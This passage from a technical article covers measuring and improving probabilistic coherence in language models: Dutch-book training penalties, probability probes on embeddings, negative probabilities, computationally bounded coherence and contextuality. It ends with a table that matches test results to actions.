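The best bets show how each answer should change. If bᵢ is the bettor's stake on event i, a small rise in the stated probability pᵢ changes the bettor's profit at a rate of −bᵢ. In the rain and train example, the bettor buys B and sells "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". A training step to reduce the profit would therefore raise the answer for B, lower the answers for the three events sold, and leave the answer for A unchanged.

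Andrews counts inconsistencies between different wordings of one problem as violations, so the same penalty would also train the model against framing shifts. All questions in a batch should give the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether the opinions of two roles should agree.

The danger is that training may buy coherence without accuracy. A model that gives rain 0.5, a late train 0.5, both 0.25 and at least one 0.75, every day and in every city, has an arbitrage profit of zero. So does a model that invents one complete story about tomorrow and answers 0 or 1 accordingly. Andrews is explicit that coherence is not enough, and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. One way to combine them is to minimise

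squared-error penalty on events with known outcomes + λ × arbitrage profit,

where the constant λ sets how much coherence counts.

*Revealed Rationality* contains no training experiment, but Andrews cites several related ones. Betz and Richardson made small models more coherent by training them further on their own output. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts became more consistent, although they had not trained for consistency. That result favours training for accuracy first, since accurate probabilities must be nearly coherent, while coherent ones can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

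A developer who does train against the profit needs other ways to judge the result. Sure-loss tests on unfamiliar kinds of events would show whether the model has learned more than the training format, and scoring its forecasts against real outcomes would show whether they got worse.

### Probabilities inside the model

The probabilities a model writes may be less coherent than the information it computes internally. Zhu and colleagues tried to recover better probabilities from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network. For each question about dice, they took the last token's embedding from the final layer. They then trained a variational autoencoder on these embeddings. This is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers, ten in this case, and rebuilds the input from them.

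The training alternated between two tasks. In one, the network rebuilt the embedding of a question from its ten numbers. In the other, the researchers reversed the sign of the first number, z, and the network had to produce the embedding of the complementary question. The other nine numbers stayed the same, so z had to carry whatever distinguishes an event from its complement. They read z as the logarithm of the odds:

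P = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ).

The method builds in the rule for complements, because replacing z with −z turns P into 1 − P. The network received neither the true probabilities nor the ones elicited from the model.

On the test questions, the recovered probabilities of an event and its complement had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.137 for the stated probabilities. The recovered probabilities don't sum to exactly 1 because the network computes z separately for each of the two questions. Without the sign-reversal task, their average difference from 1 was 0.346. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones. Their mean squared error was 0.101, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities, a difference that chance could explain, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.90.

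Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lose critical information when they put probabilities into words. If so, the probabilities recovered from embeddings should be closer to the truth than the stated ones, and the test results don't show that. The experiment also covered only dice, two small models and the simplest rule of probability, that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. For now, recovering probabilities from embeddings is a research method. A user who only wants the two numbers to add up to 1 can subtract one stated probability from 1 to get the other.

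Hess and Levine propose a broader version. It builds on a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, who trained a simple formula, called a probe, to read a probability from a model's internal state. If the probe gives q to a statement and q′ to its negation, their training penalty is

(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)².

The first term penalizes incoherence. The second is needed because a probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the first perfectly. Hess and Levine propose using several probes and many related events, and replacing the first term with the distance from the probes' answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. If even the best probes stayed far from coherence, the model might have no settled belief about those events, or the probes might have missed the belief. They have not tested the idea on a language model.

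### Negative probabilities for the three boxes

All these remedies assume that the elicited probabilities should fit a joint distribution. When nobody can check all the events together, one alternative is to keep a separate probability table for each group of events that someone could check together. Another is to use a single joint distribution and let some of its entries be negative.

For the onlooker who gives probability 0.8 to each pair of boxes differing, let t again be the entry for "all three full". The table then has to be:

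| Contents | Entry | Entry if t = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three full | t | −0.1 |
| Exactly two full (three cases) | 0.1 − t each | 0.2 each |
| Exactly one full (three cases) | 0.3 + t each | 0.2 each |
| All three empty | −0.2 − t | −0.1 |

The entries add up to 1 and reproduce all three pair tables. For example, boxes 1 and 2 are both full with probability −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, as the onlooker said.

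Since many such tables exist, theorists choose those with the smallest total size, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The minimum here is 1.4, and every t from −0.2 to 0 attains it. An ordinary distribution has a total size of 1. The excess of 0.4 equals the least the onlooker would lose on the three tickets if anybody could open all the boxes. For the seer's perfect trick, where the two opened boxes always differ, the first and last entries are −1/4, the other six are +1/4, and the total size is 2.

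de Barros and colleagues treat negative probabilities as an accounting tool, like an entry of "−30 rolls" in a shop's inventory, and agree that it would be absurd to say that an event has probability −0.1. Betting confirms this. Someone who priced a ticket on "all three full" at −0.10 would pay another person 0.10 to take it, and might then owe 1 on top. The table makes sense only because nobody can settle that ticket. Every bet that someone could settle has an ordinary price between 0 and 1, which the onlooker had already given, so the signed table adds no bets and no protection.

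It also adds little information. For the onlooker, the tables of the smallest total size allow any value from 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability that an odd number of boxes is full, although de Barros and colleagues suggest that such tables can narrow down unobserved quantities.

Their own example is an investor, Deana, who consults three experts about shares A, B and C, each as likely to rise as to fall. One expert is certain that A and B will move in opposite directions, another gives A and C a probability of 0.75 of doing so, and the third gives B and C 0.5. In the signed tables of smallest size, the probability that an odd number of the shares will rise ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Deana's situation differs from the closed boxes because anyone can look up all three share prices. If she adopts all three opinions, a bettor can charge her 2.25 for three tickets, each paying 1 if a given pair moves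 in opposite directions. At most two can pay, so she loses at least 0.25. She needs to decide which expert to trust less, and a signed table would hide the conflict between them.

De Barros and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that a signed table exists exactly when each question has the same answer frequencies in every context. A language model's answers rarely meet this condition, so signed probabilities have little practical use in testing models.

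### Coherence with limited computing power

Another way to accept a failed test is to require less of the person who made the judgments. Finding a sure loss can take an enormous amount of computation, and it may seem unfair to blame someone for missing a loss that no feasible calculation would reveal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) define a weaker form of coherence based on this idea in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*.

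Both the ordinary theory of coherence and the weaker one start from gambles, which are bets with a gain or loss for every possible case. In the ordinary theory, a person should accept any gamble that can never lose, and any sum of gambles they have already accepted. They are incoherent if this commits them to a gamble that loses in every case. The weaker theory keeps these rules, but counts a gamble as safe only if it belongs to a class whose members can be verified never to lose in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A person is then incoherent only if they are committed to a sure loss that the same kind of check can detect.

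Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the difference with bets on Einstein's height. Someone accepts two gambles that each win for some heights but together lose for every height. This person is incoherent under the ordinary definition, but under the weaker one only if they could have verified the loss efficiently. If they could not, the main theorem shows that no ordinary probability distribution represents their opinions, and that any distribution that does must contain negative values. Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory is such a case. For a single particle, the efficient check finds every safe gamble, so the two definitions agree. With two or more particles, it misses some safe gambles, which Benavoli and colleagues take to be the source of the Bell violations.

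This is an attractive account of why negative probabilities appear, but it does little to justify incoherent probabilities from a language model. The panels in this field usually have a handful of events, and free software finds the sure loss almost instantly. No software is needed to notice that one ticket has different prices under the headings RAIN and DRY. The weaker standard might be reasonable for hundreds of densely connected events, or for mathematical statements that nobody can yet prove, but we would first have to specify which checks a given model can be expected to perform. Even then, a customer who honours the model's prices would lose money to a bettor whose faster computer finds the sure loss.

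### When a bettor can exploit contextual probabilities

Some philosophers have argued that contextual probabilities are irrational even in physics, because they permit a Dutch book. In *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations*, Steeger and Teh (2018) examine how far this is true. They prove that data like the three pair tables, where every shared question has the same probabilities in each context, violate the formal condition for avoiding a Dutch book if no joint distribution fits them.

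Steeger and Teh distinguish three grades of violation, according to how badly the tables fail to fit together. In the strongest, every possible filling of the boxes contains a result to which the person gave probability 0. The seer's perfect trick is in this grade. Two opened boxes never match, so a ticket on any pair matching costs nothing, but three boxes with fixed contents always include a matching pair. A bettor could take all three tickets for free and be certain to collect at least 1. In the middle grade, some fillings contain only results that the person considers possible, but some results that the person considers possible fit into none of these fillings. The onlooker with 0.8 for each pair is in the weakest grade. The onlooker considers every result for two boxes possible, and each fits into some filling, but no joint distribution gives the stated probabilities. Tickets on the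 three pairs matching cost 0.60 in total and would pay at least 1.

These calculations assume that the contents of all three boxes determine how every ticket is settled. Steeger and Teh argue that the formal loss shows irrationality only if such complete lists of contents describe how the world might be, with each list fixing the result of every check in every context. A quantum physicist can deny that they do. If quantum states, rather than lists of fixed contents, determine the probabilities of the results, then the probabilities that avoid Dutch books are exactly those that quantum theory allows. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on a claim about the world as well as on the numbers, though Steeger and Teh call their assessment partial, and it does not show that contextual probabilities are always rational.

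For language models, that claim is usually easy to judge. When a model states probabilities for tomorrow's weather in the three cities, the weather will settle every bet, so the Dutch book is a valid criticism of those probabilities. When yes-or-no answers are sampled instead, the model has no stored reply to a question that nobody asked in a given context, so no complete list of answers exists and the formal Dutch book argument does not apply.

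### From results to action

The table below lists the patterns in the order a tester should consider them, because a badly written question or random noise can imitate most of the later ones. "Clear" means larger than noise alone would plausibly produce.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The failure disappears once the tester corrects the logical relations between the questions | Faulty question | Rewrite the question and leave the answers alone |
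| Nobody could check the events together, and each group that someone could check is coherent | No incoherence | Keep a separate table for each group |
| Single answers give a profit, but averages of repeated answers do not | Random noise | Average several answers to each question |
| No clear profit within any frame, and a clear gap between frames that carry different information | Possibly a sensible response to evidence | Keep the answers apart and check them against the model's conditional probabilities |
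| No clear profit within any frame, and a clear gap between frames that carry the same information | Pure framing shift | Fix one frame, or average over several |
| A clear profit that appears only with certain added text | Incoherence created by framing | Remove the text, or ask the related questions in one reply |
| A similar clear profit in every frame | Incoherence that does not depend on the frame | Ask the questions together, or repair the numbers by squared distance and report both sets; a developer can also train the model, with real outcomes in the mix |
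| Yes-or-no answers that never vary, or a ceiling of zero | Uninformative context test | Choose questions on which the model is undecided |
| Yes-or-no answers whose frequencies change between contexts, with no clear contextuality | Direct influence | Report the changes, and check whether the neighbouring question was relevant |
| Yes-or-no answers that are clearly contextual | More dependence on the neighbouring question than the frequencies reveal, but no sure loss | Ask for stated probabilities of the same events and run the sure-loss test |
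| No clear profit and no clear gap, but poor scores once the outcomes are known | Coherent and inaccurate | Improve the model's information or train it on outcomes; no coherence repair will help |
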